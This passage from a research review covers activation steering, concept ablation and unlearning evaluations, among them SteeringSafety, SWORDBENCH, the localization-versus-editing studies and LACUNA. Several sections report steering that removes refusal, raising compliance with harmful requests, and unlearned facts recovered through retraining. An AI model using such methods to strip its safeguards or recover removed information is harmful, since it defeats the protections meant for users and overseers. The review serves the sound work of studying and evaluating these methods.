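| Distributed alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| The same search, also trained to preserve other attributes | 60.1% | 65.6% |

These scores are weaker than they look, because a patch that did nothing would score about 50% by preserving all the other attributes and never changing the target. Training the search to preserve other attributes helped, but it still could not separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. None of the five supervised methods could separate these pairs, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the model and not in one method.

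The entanglement also comes partly from the task. To count as perfect, an edit that changes Paris's country to Japan would have to leave its continent as Europe. This is a fair test of whether the model stores the two attributes separately. But if the goal is to give the model a consistent new fact, the continent should change too. Whether a cross-effect is a fault therefore depends on the purpose of the edit.

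### Side effects on safety

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects on 18 datasets, covering areas such as bias, sycophancy, moral judgement, political views and reasoning. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with five methods. The aim was to make the models stop refusing harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias. Their measure of side effects is

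entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

over all the datasets outside the target area. If steering changes four such scores by +0.10, −0.10, 0 and 0, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 0.07. Improvements count as much as harms, so a high value means that an edit is unselective, not necessarily that it is dangerous.

Steering affected reasoning very little, with entanglement below 0.02 in every case. It had the most effect on social behaviours such as sycophancy and on moral and political judgements, with entanglement above 0.10 in Llama and about 0.05 in the other two models. In the largest individual changes, one social behaviour worsened by 76%, and removing refusal lowered performance on moral judgement by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political answers to the left in one model and to the right in another.

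Two methods with the same target could also have different side effects. When the researchers steered Llama against unsupported claims, one method also reduced contradictions of the text in the prompt, while another increased them. One would expect this if many different vectors can have the same intended effect.

Siu and colleagues also rank methods by dividing effectiveness by entanglement. This can mislead because effectiveness is the gain divided by the room left for improvement, while entanglement isn't rescaled in this way. Suppose an edit raises its target score from 0.90 to 0.92 and shifts every other score by 0.02. Its effectiveness is 0.2 and its entanglement is 0.02, so its ratio is 10, even though it changed every score by the same amount. Some of the highest ratios were for bias, where the models already scored well and steering achieved little.

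By default, the researchers rejected any steering setting that changed the model's next-token predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Dropping this filter made steering more effective against refusal and hallucination but often more than doubled the entanglement. They then tried conditional steering, which applies the edit only if the prompt's activation is similar enough to a reference direction. The most useful result was for refusal, where conditional steering was as effective as steering without the filter and kept entanglement close to the filtered level.

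Conditional steering worked less well on bias because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts used for calibration, so the condition often triggered when it should not have. It also failed to prevent side effects in Llama when the target was hallucination. The model complied with harmful requests more often, and became more biased and worse at moral judgement.

Because the condition controls only when the edit runs, it can reduce side effects without changing the edited direction or its overlap with anything else. Judged by place, the conditional and unconditional versions would therefore score the same. But the behaviours are no more separate inside the model than before, so the cross-effect can still occur when a single prompt triggers the edit and also calls for another behaviour.

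Testing outputs also lets researchers compare an edit with a prompt, which involves no chosen subspace. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that, on the two models tested, no activation steering method achieved a stronger intended effect than a prompt without also causing greater overall side effects. This result depends on how one combines the side effects into a single score, so someone who cares mainly about one of them might reach a different conclusion.

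### Removing concepts from images

Image models offer a cleaner test because researchers can edit the final representation of the whole image without choosing a layer or token. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) ablates directions for concepts such as "smiling" from this representation and passes the result to a small classifier. It measures collateral damage as the drop in the classifier's accuracy on images that don't contain the concept.

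The table shows averages for 39 concepts in photographs of faces, using the image model DINOv2. The classifier had to tell whether the person was male.

| How the researchers found the direction | Highest cosine with another concept | Collateral damage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (a linear classifier) | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Difference in means | 0.82 | 15.3 |
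| Weighting each coordinate by how well it detects the concept | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| The same weighting, applied to sparse autoencoder features | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The directions with the least overlap and those with the most both did little damage. Only a classifier of one or two layers follows the edit, so overlap can predict damage poorly even without a deep network to mix the edits.

A good edit must cause little collateral damage and also have its intended effect. Ablating a direction that the classifier ignores causes no damage but achieves nothing. To check whether ablation works, Zaigrajew and colleagues used pairs of images with and without an added flaw, and measured what share of the accuracy loss caused by the flaw remained after ablation. If a watermark lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% and ablation raises it to 84%, the remaining share is 6/30, or 0.2.

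Again, a direction that detects a concept need not be the one through which the concept affects the output. On two kinds of watermark, ablating the support vector machine's direction left shares of 0.39 and 0.69, while ablating a direction that was much worse at detecting the watermarks left only 0.04 and 0.15. With one type of image noise, the support vector machine detected the noise perfectly, but ablating its direction slightly reduced accuracy.

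The researchers also measure cross-concept robustness, which is the fraction of a direction's detection score for its own concept that remains after they ablate another concept's direction. For example, if the detection score falls from 0.90 to 0.81, the robustness is 0.9. A concept's overall robustness is the lowest value over all the other concepts. Directions with less overlap tended to be more robust, but neither overlap nor robustness reliably predicted the effects on the classifier.

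### Does it help to know where a model stores a fact?

Place can also mean the part of the model that holds the information an edit is supposed to change. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether it helps to find that part first and then edit it, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

They used causal tracing, a form of denoising, to locate a fact. They first added random noise to the subject of a prompt. In one example, adding noise to "Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0.1%. They then restored the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the probability came back. Separately, they used ROME to insert a false answer at different layers.

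The tracing results did not predict where the edits would work. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so this comparison left little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing results never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues conclude that finding where a model carries information is a different problem from finding where to edit it, since an edit elsewhere can override that information.

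Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the reverse inference, that if an edit succeeds, the edited location encodes the behavior. They began with an existing method that makes a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by steering the 16 attention heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones. With the standard steering vectors, steering these heads worked far better than steering random sets of 16, which looks like good evidence that they encode truthfulness.

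The advantage disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Random sets were then often as good as the selected one, and both did about as well as training all the heads. When heads were trained one at a time, 5 of 24 chosen at random matched the result of training all the heads, though none of the 5 was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

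Each edit acted only through the chosen heads, but its strength could depend on the outputs of every head in the same layer, so the edits were less local than they sound. The result, like the patching illusion, shows that a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model normally does something. It doesn't prove that the model has no particular place for truthfulness, since a trained edit may create a new route to the same answers.

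To support a claim about mechanism, researchers should therefore show that the edit changes the output, compare it with equally well-optimised edits elsewhere, and check that the model uses the proposed subspace on ordinary inputs. Showing that an edit is safe to use instead requires evidence that its effects hold up on realistic prompts, at the strength in use and together with any other edits. The comparison and the subspace check aren't needed for this, because if steering a random head makes a model more truthful without harming anything else, it doesn't matter to users whether the model normally handles truthfulness somewhere else.

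### When safe use depends on the mechanism

The two kinds of claim are harder to separate when someone might try to undo an edit. A model may stop giving information that it still stores, and rewording the prompt or training the model a little further may then bring it back. The best evidence for this comes from edits to weights rather than activations.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, attribute the problem to how researchers locate facts. Causal tracing and similar methods identify components that affect the output, but these components may only extract a fact that earlier layers have already looked up. Guo and colleagues instead searched for the MLP layers that perform the lookup. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, these were the layers where a probe's accuracy at reading the sport rose sharply.

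They then trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give wrong sports for selected athletes, changing only the chosen components. Only edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions. To test whether the old facts remained, the researchers retrained the models on the right answers for half of the athletes and asked about the other half. The models recovered about 20% of the forgotten facts after edits to the lookup layers, and up to 63% after edits to components chosen by causal tracing. Probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly in the early layers of the models edited using causal tracing. The retraining test was informative for only one of the editing tasks, because on the others the models relearned the facts too easily or not at all.

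Nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact, so in *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose the location themselves. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of groups of invented people. For each group, they updated only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied methods for removing information and checked which weights the methods changed.

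On email addresses in the smaller model, the method that removed information best was barely better than chance at targeting the right weights. When one weight held the information and another did not, its changes pointed to the right one 51.5% of the time. A simple method that was given the right weights scored 91.5%. The two methods were nearly equal when judged only by whether the model still gave the addresses. But after further training on other people's details, the model leaked fewer of the removed addresses if the edit had targeted the right weights.

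The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the two methods also used different training objectives. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, they resisted the attack equally well. Boglioni and colleagues also point out that ordinary training may spread a memory over much of the network, in which case there would be no small set of weights to target.
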